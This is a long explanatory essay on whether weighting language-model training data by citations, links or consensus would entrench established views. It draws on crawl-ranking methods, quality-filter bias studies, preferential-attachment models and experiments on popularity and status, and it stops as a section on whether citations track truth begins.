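# Would credibility-weighted training data lock in established views and suppress correct new ones?

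## What is credibility-weighted curation, and how much of it happens already?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It learns to do this from a corpus, a collection of documents that its developers choose and that can run to trillions of words. Credibility-weighted curation means choosing, repeating or down-weighting those documents according to a score meant to measure how far their source can be trusted. The score might count citations, links from other websites or readers' votes, or it might measure how well a document agrees with others on the same subject.

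The case for doing so is that the web contains a great deal of spam, error and invention, and nobody can check billions of pages by hand. But all of these scores are based on how other people have responded to a document, and a claim can be true before anyone has responded to it, or while most specialists still reject it. How much this biases models depends partly on how common such weighting already is. It is quite common, though mostly indirect, and less of it uses citations than one might expect.

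### From web page to training text

A developer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a document the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. In symbols, training tries to make this quantity small:

L = − Σ_d w_d Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

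The outer sum runs over documents d, the inner sum over the tokens x_t of each document, and w_d is the weight that the developer gives the document. The formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence and a true one affect the model about equally if they occur equally often in similar surroundings. This is why the make-up of the corpus matters so much. Curation mostly concerns this phase, pre-training, which Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, distinguishes from the later fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the model's behaviour with, for instance, human ratings of its answers.

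Developers choose the corpus in stages, starting with crawling. A crawler is a program that follows links and downloads the pages it reaches. It can fetch only a small part of the web, so somebody has to set a rule for which pages it fetches. Filtering then removes most of what the crawler downloaded. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* lists the usual steps: keeping one language, removing pages that contain certain keywords, deleting duplicates, and running a quality filter, which scores documents and drops those below a cutoff. In *DataComp-LM*, a public testbed for comparing training sets, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) started from 240 trillion tokens of web text and ended with 3.8 trillion, about 1.6 percent.

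Weighting is the last stage, when developers decide how often the model trains on each remaining source. A common recipe took 67 percent of the text from the filtered web and 33 percent from Wikipedia, books, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, scientific preprints and program code. This is already a rough form of credibility weighting, because developers choose sources they trust by name and give them a larger share of the training text than their size alone would. When Li and colleagues added the trusted sources to loosely filtered web text, their models improved, but adding them to the best-filtered text made the models slightly worse.

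At any of these stages, a developer who distrusts a document can drop it, down-weight it, or label it. Dropping it sets w_d to zero, and a claim that appears only in dropped documents never reaches the model. Down-weighting keeps the document in the corpus with a smaller w_d, which in practice means sampling it less often or repeating other documents more. Labelling keeps the document and attaches a source label, a tag naming its origin that the model reads along with the text. Only dropping is irreversible for that model, and it is also the most common choice for web text.

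### Novel, heterodox and under-cited claims

"Correct but unpopular" covers several situations that a given score will treat differently. A novel claim is one that nobody has made before, and it may be uncontroversial, as with a routine measurement of a new compound. A heterodox claim contradicts what most specialists in the field believe at the time. Continental drift was heterodox among geologists in the 1930s, though it was no longer new. Under-cited work has fewer citations than its later record, or its correctness, would lead one to expect. It may agree entirely with accepted views but have appeared in a journal that few people read.

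A citation signal scores a document by its citations, and a link signal scores a site by its position in the network of web links. Both tend to rank new and under-cited work low, because citations and links take time and an audience to accumulate. They need not penalize a heterodox claim if it is famous. A consensus signal, based on votes or on agreement with other sources, penalizes heterodox claims the most, but it may pass an obscure document that repeats what everyone else says.

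### Links: how Common Crawl ranks the web

The clearest example of a link signal in use is at the crawling stage. Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit, has archived web pages since 2008 and provides the archive for free. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 (64 percent) had trained on some filtered version of it. The archive supplied more than 80 percent of the tokens for GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model from which ChatGPT was developed.

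Common Crawl ranks websites by harmonic centrality. For a site x the score is

H(x) = Σ_{y≠x} 1/d(y, x)

where the sum runs over all other sites y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links a reader must follow to get from y to x. A site that links to x directly adds 1, a site two clicks away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to x adds nothing.

In an example with five sites, A is an encyclopedia that the other four link to. A links to B, B also links to C, and C also links to D. D and the newcomer, N, link only to A, and no site links to N yet.

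| Site | Who links to it | H(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, N | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| B | A | 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2.5 |
| C | B | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 ≈ 2.17 |
| D | C | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08 |
| N | nobody | 0 |

N scores zero whatever its pages contain. Its own link to A does nothing for it, although that link raises the score of every established site. One incoming link changes the picture a good deal: if D links to N, N's score becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08, and if the encyclopedia links to it instead, 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2.5. So the measure puts a steep step between no link and one link, and rewards being close to the centre after that. (Why links gather around sites that already have them is a question about cumulative advantage, and comes later.)

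Baack, who interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main engineer, describes how the crawl uses the score. The organisation keeps a database of known addresses, about 25 billion in August 2023. Each address starts with its domain's score, and the software then adds or subtracts points based on when it last fetched the page, favouring pages it has never fetched or has not fetched for a while. It adjusts the score threshold until the crawl reaches its planned size of three to five billion pages. The score also determines how many pages each domain may contribute. Common Crawl chose harmonic centrality because its staff think it resists spam better than the alternatives, including Google's PageRank, which gives more weight to links from important sites. Burns (2026), writing for Common Crawl in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking*, confirms that the crawler still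 uses these measures to set its priorities.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), also from Common Crawl, estimated how much the rule skews the archive by simulating a crawler with room for a tenth of the available pages. Fetching websites in order of centrality gathered between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as fetching them at random, depending on which of ten classifiers defined quality. A crawler with perfect knowledge of each site's quality would have gathered 4 to 8 times as many as random fetching. Ordering by centrality also cut the number of top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .org) from 422 to 223. The rankings change little over time. Site ranks in releases up to about 15 months apart had correlations of 0.85 or more, so a site at the bottom one year is likely to be near the bottom the next.

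"Quality" in these figures is a classifier's guess at how useful a page will be for training, which is different from whether the page is true. Still, in one crawl Ostendorff found almost no relation between how fully Common Crawl had fetched a site and the share of good pages on it (a correlation of −0.08 across 5.7 million websites), which gives little support to the idea that central sites are the ones worth reading. If unfetched pages resemble fetched ones, tens of millions of good pages probably sat unfetched at known addresses. A disproportionate share of them were on the sites of national and regional news publishers and in scholarly repositories, where one would look for under-cited papers. But Common Crawl had fetched nearly all the known pages of most sites, so limits on how many pages it fetches from each site hardly affect them. Getting into the database may be the harder barrier,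 since that also depends on centrality.

### Votes and citations at second hand

Some early filtering of training data relied on votes and citations. In 2019 OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for its model GPT-2, from pages linked in posts with at least three upvotes on the discussion site Reddit. This was a very crude measure of consensus, because three upvotes were enough, and it left out any page that nobody had posted. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined a public replica of the corpus and found that 1 percent of its 311,000 domains supplied 75 percent of its documents. The top domains were those of the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*.

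A year later, OpenAI needed far more text for GPT-3 than Reddit's users had recommended, so it trained a classifier to distinguish a reference collection (WebText-like pages, Wikipedia and books) from random Common Crawl pages by their words and short word sequences. It then sampled pages according to their scores. In 2023, Meta used a similar classifier for LLaMA, but its reference collection was pages that Wikipedia articles cite as sources. Of the well-documented filters, this one is the closest to a citation signal.

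However, neither classifier scored a page by its own citations or upvotes. Votes and citations determined only the training examples, and the classifier then scored every page on its wording. A page that nobody has cited can therefore pass if it reads like the pages that Wikipedia cites. This helps novel and under-cited claims considerably, because the filter does not penalize them for lacking citations. It can instead penalize people whose writing differs from the reference collection, even if their pages are widely cited.

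Two studies have measured who they are. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools, in richer, better-educated and more urban places, scored higher. Each effect was small on its own. A school's average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. Together, all the school and neighbourhood variables explained 14 percent of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above those about food. Pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored five points lower.

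The same team also tested whether the filter could tell reliable news from unreliable news. They scored 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as highly factual and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings, and found no significant difference between the two distributions of scores. Wherever a developer sets the cutoff, the filter will therefore keep about the same share of each group. This can be expressed as a filter's likelihood ratio, which is the share of correct claims it keeps divided by the share of wrong claims it keeps. If the ratio is 1, passing the filter carries no information about whether a claim is true. The experiment doesn't measure this ratio directly, because it compared outlets rather than claims, and unreliable outlets print many true sentences. But it does suggest that a filter can favour the prose of respectable newspapers without favouring accuracy.

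In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied adult authors on a larger scale. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used the self-descriptions there to identify each site's subject, its author's occupation and its location, and ran ten published filters on another page from the same site. For the classifiers, they tried a lenient setting, which removes the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, and a severe one, which keeps only the highest-scoring tenth. If a classifier's scores were unrelated to who wrote the page, it would remove 10 percent of each group's pages in the lenient setting and keep 10 percent in the severe one.

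At the severe setting, the LLaMA-style filter kept 28 percent of pages from news and media sites and 22 percent from research and university sites. At the lenient setting, it removed 21 percent of pages in a cluster of personal blogs and 20 percent in one for furniture and jewellery. The spread between occupations was wider with the GPT-3-style filter, which kept 38 percent of pages by people who called themselves correspondents and removed 33 percent of those by home inspectors. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations were at a slight disadvantage under all the quality classifiers. The effect of geography was largest in the programs that detect English. One program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, even though all the pages had already passed an initial English test.

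Lucy and colleagues expected organisations, which have editors to polish their text, to fare better than individuals under the filters, but they fared worse. For example, a set of hand-written rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'. The gap persisted within subjects for nine of the ten filters. The exception was the filter built on Wikipedia's references, which matters here because that filter derives from citations and the worry is about lone authors with unusual ideas. But the filters generally sort by subject and register, so they pose little risk to a dissenting professor who writes in an academic style and a greater risk to a tradesman with a correct observation about damp.

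### Agreement between documents

Consensus signals in the fuller sense, where a program compares what documents say, exist so far mainly at answering time. Many systems search for relevant documents when a user asks a question and place them in front of the model together with the question. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, proposed scoring these retrieved documents by their similarity to one another. The method turns each document i into a list of numbers, λ_i, that represents its meaning, and assumes that somewhere among the documents lies an unobserved true one, λ*. A document's credibility is then

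s_i = 1 / E‖λ_i − λ*‖²

that is, one over its expected squared distance from the truth. Nobody knows λ*, but if the documents err independently, the distances between them are enough to work with. Writing δ_ij for the expected squared distance between documents i and j, any three documents give

E‖λ_i − λ*‖² = ½(δ_ij + δ_ik − δ_jk)

Suppose documents 1 and 2 nearly agree, with δ_12 = 1, and document 3 differs from both, with δ_13 = δ_23 = 5. The estimated distance from the truth is ½(1 + 5 − 5) = 0.5 for each of the first two and ½(5 + 5 − 1) = 4.5 for the third. The credibility scores are 2, 2 and 0.22. The third document scores a ninth as high as each of the others, and would do so even if it were the only correct one.

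CrEst passes the scores to the model either as words in the prompt (low, medium or high credibility) or by changing how much attention the model pays to each document. This often helps. The prompting version raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 59.7 to 64.3 percent on a standard set of factual questions, though it lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B from 26.6 to 22.6 percent on a different set. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable, but argue that this is rare, which may well be true for everyday factual questions. When a heterodox claim is correct, however, most specialists are by definition wrong. The independence assumption also looks doubtful in that case, since documents that share a mistake have often copied it from a common source. CrEst changes neither the training corpus nor the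 model's parameters, so its effects end when a user switches it off.

### From prestige to usefulness

Since about 2024, published recipes have moved from selecting pages that respected people endorse to selecting pages that raise test scores when models train on them. Li and colleagues ran the comparison that probably did most to discourage the use of link signals in filtering. They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on the same pool of text under different filters and scored each model on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Basic cleaning alone gave 27.5. Keeping only the top fifth of pages by PageRank, a link-based measure, lowered the score to 26.1. The best filter, a simple word-based classifier, gave 30.2.

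That classifier learned from two kinds of good examples: question-and-answer text written for training chatbots, and high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Votes still helped choose the examples, but they now selected for clear explanation. With larger models and only the top tenth of pages kept, these examples scored 41.0 as a reference collection, compared with 35.7 for Wikipedia.

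Other filters of the period rest on the same idea. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used public corpus, keeps pages that a classifier rates as having educational value. *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) describes a competing method, Benchmark-Targeted Ranking, which selects documents that resemble the questions in the tests developers use to compare models. Neither counts citations, but selecting for resemblance to tests may still make a corpus favour established subjects, and perhaps established answers, because a test's answer key records what the people who wrote it regard as settled. Comparing models on these tests cannot show how strong that effect is, because tests of settled questions would not detect the loss of a correct heterodox claim.

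Some proposals for crawling have also begun to rank pages by usefulness rather than links. *CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) replaces the link score in a crawler's queue with a quality filter's score. The crawler starts from seed pages, fetches the pages they link to, scores the text of each with the classifier from *DataComp-LM*, follows the links on the best ones, and repeats. Yu, Liu and Xiong simulated this on a stored snapshot of 900 million English pages, and compared it with other crawlers by training a small model on the 20 million pages each one collected. Their benchmark was a model trained on pages that a filter chose from the whole snapshot. Crawling by number of incoming links reached 69.5 percent of the benchmark's performance, crawling at random 78.1 percent, and the new method 95.3 percent. By their estimate, the new method matched a link-based crawler while fetching 21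 percent as many pages. A new site with no reputation could do well under this method if the crawler reaches a page that links to it and its prose scores well with the classifier. Common Crawl, however, still ranks pages by links.

Badoni and colleagues revived the link signal in a different form, using a site's position in the link network to select from documents that a crawler had already collected. To their knowledge, nobody had selected or weighted documents this way before. They tested models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Choosing sites by a PageRank-like score gave an average of 39.6 percent on 23 tasks, against 39.8 for random choice. Taking half the text from the most central sites and half from the most peripheral gave 41.4, with centrality measured by how often a site lies on the shortest path between two others. Peripheral sites alone improved performance on science and factual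 knowledge from 34.2 to 35.4, while central sites alone lowered it slightly. Differences of about a point between small models are weak evidence, but like the other experiments, they give no reason to think that a model learns more facts from well-connected sites.

### How far citation weighting is practice

Explicit citation weighting, which gives a document more weight in a training corpus when more people have cited it, is for now a proposal. Ostendorff surveyed published pipelines in October 2026 and found that their quality filters use only the text of a page. The nearest things to a link or citation signal in production were blocklists of unwanted domains and corpora that, like WebText, start from links shared on social sites. The main exception is harmonic centrality in Common Crawl, which affects which pages are available to filter.

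Citation counts have also been used to train models to judge and propose research ideas. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) drew 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints, matched by field and year, and trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. One model's accuracy rose from 69.7 to 82.7 percent. They then used one of these judges to train a second model to propose research ideas, giving higher rewards to ideas that the judge predicted would attract more citations. The procedure does not change the pre-training corpus, and the study is not evidence about commercial products. But it uses citations much more directly than LLaMA's filter did, and it applies them to deciding which new ideas deserve pursuit.

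The leading laboratories' private practices are harder to establish. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, according to Baack, and need not follow Common Crawl's rule or anyone else's. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that even the developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, models whose parameters anyone can download, did not release their training sets and described them coarsely if at all. Outsiders could not tell from such descriptions whether a laboratory weighted scientific papers by their citation counts.

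## Why do citations and links accumulate on work that is already known?

Authors don't have time to read everything relevant to their subject, so they cite what they have come across, which is more likely to be work that others already cite. Work that has attention therefore gains more of it, a process called cumulative advantage. Citations would measure quality fairly well if authors read everything relevant and cited the best of it. As it is, a curator who scores documents by citations or links builds this advantage into the scores. How much that matters depends on how strong the feedback is compared with real differences in quality. The feedback looks overwhelming in simple models, but the best field data suggest it is more modest, with some important exceptions.

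### The Matthew effect

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton reported that Nobel laureates interviewed by his colleague Harriet Zuckerman repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for their work, and unknown scientists get too little for work of the same standard. Merton named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. He saw it mainly where scientists of unequal rank wrote a paper together or made the same discovery independently. The laureates had benefited from the injustice they described, which makes them more believable than its victims might be, but Merton was still relying on their recollections rather than on measurements.

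Twenty years later, Merton added a case with citation counts in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*. In 1966 the population geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby published two papers back to back in the same journal issue. They had done all the work together and took turns as first author. The paper with Hubby's name first had since received about 310 citations, and the one with Lewontin's name first about 525. Lewontin was much better known to the geneticists who read the papers, and the two men attributed the gap to the Matthew effect. But one paper described a method and the other its results, so some of the gap may be due to that difference instead.

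Merton also thought the effect helped scientists choose what to read. Surveys at the time suggested that a chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, so readers had to be selective. In a study by the American Psychological Association, the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23 percent of psychologists' choices of what to read. Choosing by author is sensible for each reader, because people who have done important work are more likely than others to do it again. But the expectation partly confirms itself, because a physicist who expects a paper by Enrico Fermi to be important reads it more carefully, and so gets more out of it, than if the same paper had come from a stranger. Merton retold a story about Lord Rayleigh, whose name was missing from a manuscript he submitted to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The committee rejected the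 paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

### Price's model

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price put the idea into mathematical form in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In his model, papers appear one after another, and each cites m earlier papers on average. The probability that a reference goes to a given paper is proportional to k + a, where k is the number of citations the paper already has and a is a positive constant. Without the constant, a paper with no citations could never get its first. Price set a to 1, in effect counting publication itself as a citation. He noted that his model used only the half of the Gospel verse in which those who have are given more, since a paper loses nothing when an author fails to cite it. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka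 Albert independently arrived at the special case where a equals m while working on links between web pages. They called the process preferential attachment, and the same mathematics is now used for both citations and links.

The model's main prediction takes only a few steps. Suppose a field has n papers. They make m citations each, so they also receive m each on average, and the values of k + a add up to n(m + a). Each new paper then brings an older one with k citations an expected m(k + a) / (n(m + a)) more. Let p_k be the fraction of papers that have exactly k citations. Once these fractions have settled down, they satisfy

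p_k = m/(m + a) × [(k − 1 + a) p_{k−1} − (k + a) p_k]

The left side is the number of papers with k citations that the field must gain, per new publication, for the fraction to stay the same. On the right, papers join the group by receiving their kth citation and leave it by receiving another. Rearranging gives

p_k / p_{k−1} = (k + a − 1) / (k + a + 1 + a/m)

For large k this ratio is close to 1 − (2 + a/m)/k, which is the signature of a power law:

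p_k ∝ k^−(2 + a/m)

So the exponent is a little above 2 when a is small compared with m, and 3 when they are equal. Real citations fit this quite well. Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The backbone of science*, measured exponents between 2.25 and 3.10 in five fields. In network science, where the exponent was 2.33, papers with at least 200 citations should be about 40 percent as common as papers with at least 100, and the same ratio should hold for each further doubling.

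All the papers in this model are equally good and differ only in luck and when they appeared, yet a few end up with an enormous share of the citations. Large differences in quality could produce a similar curve, so the lopsidedness of real citation counts is not evidence for or against the idea that a few papers are far better than the rest. Telling the two explanations apart takes other predictions or experiments.

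### The first-mover advantage

One such prediction concerns timing. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, worked out how many citations a paper should expect given its place in the order of publication, t, which runs from 0 for the first paper in a field to 1 for the latest. In the notation used here, the answer is

γ(t) = a (t^(−m/(m + a)) − 1)

With a and m both equal to 10, a paper published when 1 percent of the field's eventual literature exists will have, on average, 90 citations by the end. The average falls to 10 for a paper published at 25 percent and to about 1 for a paper published at 81 percent. The early papers are at first the only ones available to cite, and the feedback then preserves their lead indefinitely.

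Newman compared the formula with 2,407 physics papers on the theory of networks, a field that barely existed in physics before 1998. The first tenth of the papers had an average of 101 citations in 2008. The second tenth, published only slightly later, had 26, and the most recent tenth had 0.08. The general shape matched the prediction, but some early papers were cited less than timing alone would predict, and a fair number of late papers were cited much more than the formula predicts, which suggests that authors pay some attention to a paper's content. Papers on adult neural stem cells showed no first-mover effect, probably because they belonged to a larger, older field and had never been the only ones to cite.

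The first papers on a subject may deserve their citations. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, came closer to holding content equal. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, to find cases where separate teams had raced to publish the same discovery. The losing teams received 21 percent fewer citations. They were also less likely to get into top journals, so the 21 percent probably includes some effect of the journal. Coming second did reduce citations, but by much less than the fourfold gap between the first and second tenths of Newman's papers, which suggests that much of that gap came from what the papers were about.

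Price's model also leaves out the aging of papers, most of which stop attracting citations after some years. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) point out in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* that models of this type cannot account for papers that win recognition after decades of neglect.

### Two equally good papers

The role of luck is easiest to see with two papers. Suppose A and B are equally good, are published at the same time, and have one citation each. Each new citation goes to A or B with probability proportional to that paper's citation count. Probability theorists call this a Pólya urn, after a version in which someone draws a coloured ball at random from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour.

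The first new citation is a coin toss. If A gets it, A leads by 2 to 1 and has a two-thirds chance of getting the next, and so on. After n new citations, the probability of any particular sequence in which A received j of them is j!(n − j)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order in which they came. There are n!/(j!(n − j)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives

P(A receives j of the n new citations) = 1/(n + 1)

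which does not depend on j. After 100 new citations, A is exactly as likely to have received all of them as to have received 50. In the long run A's share settles at some fixed value, and that value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In half of all histories it ends up below 25 percent or above 75, so that one paper finishes with at least three times as many citations as its equal. In one history out of five, one of the papers takes at least 90 percent. Early accidents matter a great deal, too. If A had started with two citations and B with one, A would have had a 75 percent chance of finishing ahead.

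The example exaggerates the role of luck in real citations, partly because each paper starts with a count of one, which corresponds to Price's choice of a = 1. A larger constant means that authors more often find papers by routes other than existing citations, so early luck matters less. Newman estimated the constant at 6.38 for the papers on network theory. If each paper in the urn starts with a weight of 6, a split of 75 to 25 or worse happens in only about 7 percent of histories.

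The other feature is that the papers are equally good. Suppose instead that authors can tell that A is better, so that each of A's existing citations is twice as effective as each of B's at attracting the next. A then ends up with nearly all the citations, however the first few draws went, because B's count grows only as the square root of A's. Cumulative advantage amplifies the differences that authors perceive, rightly or wrongly. It helps good work pull away from mediocre work if authors recognise it, but if most of them wrongly reject a heterodox claim, it produces a citation gap that looks like a decisive verdict against the claim.

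### Experiments on popularity and status

Nobody can rerun history to check whether a famous paper would become famous again, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran a comparable test with pop music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, often called the Music Lab, 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others each entered one of eight separate "worlds", where every song started with zero downloads and visitors could also see how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the visitors who couldn't see download counts.

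Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single list with the most downloaded songs at the top. In both experiments, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds than among the visitors who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger with the ranked list. The comparison between the two experiments is somewhat weaker than the comparisons within them because recruitment had changed. According to the paper's supplement, 36 percent of participants were female in the first experiment and 74 percent in the second.

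Salganik and colleagues found that better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other outcome was possible. This resembles an urn model in which people notice large differences in quality and miss small ones. The results don't show what percentage of a song's success came from quality and what percentage from luck. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters showed visitors false download counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered. Citations ought to be less arbitrary than downloads, at least where people bother to check, because scientists can repeat a measurement or find a hole in a proof, while music is a matter of taste.

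Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, carried out the most careful test of this in science. They studied biomedical researchers whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder, had appointed as investigators. The appointment brings great honour and a lot of money, so researchers may well produce better papers afterwards. To isolate the effect of the honour, Azoulay and colleagues looked only at papers that the winners had published before their appointment, since neither the money nor the title could improve those. They paired each with a paper by a scientist who had won a respected early-career prize but not the appointment, which gave 3,636 pairs. The two papers in each pair had appeared in the same journal in the same year, with the same number of authors, and had gathered citations at almost the same rate until the appointment.

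They first made the cruder comparison common in earlier research, matching scientists instead of papers and counting citations to work published after the appointment. In that comparison, the winners' papers received about 10 more citations each, or 12 percent, but most of that gain could reflect better-funded research. In the matched pairs of papers, the winners' old papers gained citations after the appointment, but the effect was small and short-lived, and largest for papers published shortly before the appointment. For those recent papers, The Scientist's *The HHMI Bump* put the gain at 12 percent. So among biomedical researchers who are already successful, a jump in status only slightly raises citations to a given paper, and most of the apparent advantage of high-status authors has other causes.

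This may still understate how much status affects citations in general. The comparison group were also prizewinners, so the study compared very high status with high status. The matching also treats citations before the appointment as a measure of quality, although reputation may already have contributed to them. Azoulay and colleagues found a larger effect for papers that were in less prestigious journals, were in new areas of science, or combined several fields, and for winners who had been less prominent beforehand.

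Anonymous review allows a more direct experiment, because researchers can show different reviewers the same paper under different names. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real paper by two members of the research team. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, his former student, had 42, according to Palan's *What's in a name?*. The team submitted the paper to a finance journal and invited some 3,300 researchers to review it, a figure from the news story *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*. Reviewers saw either Smith or Inoua listed as the only author, or no name.

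| Author shown | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% |

The text was the same, so the whole difference of 42 percentage points came from the name. The paper did 17 points worse with an unknown name than with no name. But the experiment held quality fixed, so it doesn't measure how much quality matters when it varies, and it covered only one paper in one field.

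These figures show a larger effect of status than the Howard Hughes appointment did, probably because the reviewers had less other information to go on. A reviewer with an unpublished manuscript has no citation count or journal name to use, and may find the argument hard to assess. Readers of a paper that has been in a good journal for years have both, so the author's name adds little. That fits Azoulay and colleagues' finding that status matters more for work in new areas. Some of the bias therefore enters before a paper has any citations, when editors and reviewers decide whether and where it will appear. Its citation count will then reflect that bias, even if the people who later cite the paper ignore names.

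### Links and search engines

Links accumulate through a similar loop. People link to pages they have seen, and they mostly see pages that other sites link to or that search engines rank highly. Search engines use links in their rankings, so they could strengthen this loop, and Junghoo Cho and Sourashis Roy argued in *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity* (2004) that they do. In their model, a new page takes far longer to become known when people use a search engine that puts popular pages first than when they follow links from page to page. The Music Lab's second experiment used a similar ranked list, which did make success more unequal.

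Two years later, Santo Fortunato and colleagues compared this idea with data on web traffic in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (2006). Popular sites received far less traffic than the theory predicted. Their explanation was that people search for different things. A site with thousands of links will rank first for a broad query such as "health", but a query about a rare disease or an old tractor part may match only a few pages, so an obscure page can come first. Because so many queries are narrow, search engines send a good deal of traffic to pages that few people link to.

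The disagreement is about how fast visits rise with links. Suppose visits are proportional to k^β, where k is now the number of incoming links, and new links follow visits. If β is 1, the final shares of two equally good pages depend on luck, as with the two papers in the urn. If β is greater than 1, one page eventually gets practically all new links. If it is less than 1, their shares drift towards equality. At β = 0.8, for example, a page with a hundred times as many links gets only about forty times as many visits. Fortunato and colleagues' traffic data suggested a value below 1, so varied queries seem to weaken the effect considerably, though popular pages still get most of the visits.

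There is other evidence that the web is more open to newcomers than Price's model implies. Newman notes that Lada Adamic and Bernardo Huberman looked for a first-mover advantage among websites and found none, so a new site can evidently overtake older ones. But all of this evidence dates from the early 2000s, and search engines have changed a lot since then. (Language models now recommend sources too, and whether they favour famous ones is discussed later.) Search also doesn't help a site that nobody has linked to yet, because a crawler has to find a page before a search engine can send anyone to it.

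### How far a curator can trust a count

A paper's raw citation count depends on its quality, but also on its age, its field, its authors' reputations and luck. Age is the easiest of these to correct for. For each paper on network theory, Newman measured how many standard deviations its count was above the average for papers of about the same date. The most cited paper in the set, with 2,623 citations, was 7.1 standard deviations above average, and a 2006 paper with only 63 citations was 7.2 above. Raw counts would score the first paper more than forty times higher than the second, although the two were about equally exceptional for their time.

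Luck still affects citation counts after that correction, and the urn gives a rough idea of how much. Chance alone would make two papers of the same age and field differ by at least a factor of three in half of all cases under Price's original constant, and in about 7 percent under the weaker feedback that fits network theory. A factor of two between such papers therefore means very little, and Lewontin and Hubby's twin papers differed by close to that much. But even with Price's constant, luck produces a hundredfold gap in only about one in fifty runs of the urn, so something else must distinguish the papers. It could be correctness, but it could also be a fashionable subject or a famous author.

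Citation counts partly reflect real use. Jeong and colleagues had a language model read papers in five fields and pick out the few references that had supplied each paper's key ideas or methods. Ranking papers by these citations alone gave a similar order to ranking them by all citations, with rank correlations of about 0.67 to 0.73, and the most cited papers were usually the same in both rankings. However, the selection was unstable, since two similar prompts produced lists of references that overlapped by only about a third. A paper can also supply a key idea to hundreds of others and still be wrong.

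Low citation counts are the practical difficulty for a curator. A high count among papers of the same age is fairly good evidence that specialists found a paper useful. A low count is much weaker evidence that they examined it and rejected it, because most papers start with few readers and the feedback keeps many of them from gaining more. Nearly all of the newest tenth of Newman's papers had no citations, whatever their quality. Names and other signs of status also matter more when a paper is in a minor journal, opens a new area or crosses between fields, which is where a novel or heterodox claim is most likely to appear. A citation cutoff would mostly drop documents of these kinds, for which counts are the weakest evidence of merit.

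## Do citations and expert agreement track truth?

A paper can be useful to many researchers and still be wrong, so a curator who wants accurate training data needs to know whether highly cited papers are right more often than others. Specialists can also cite a paper they privately doubt, so whether the claims most of them accept are more likely to be true is a separate question. Indicators that are easier to obtain than expert judgement, such as a journal's rank or a machine-learning model's score, might predict correctness even if citations don't. The evidence is discouraging for citations, better for experts' direct judgement, and mixed for machine-learning models.

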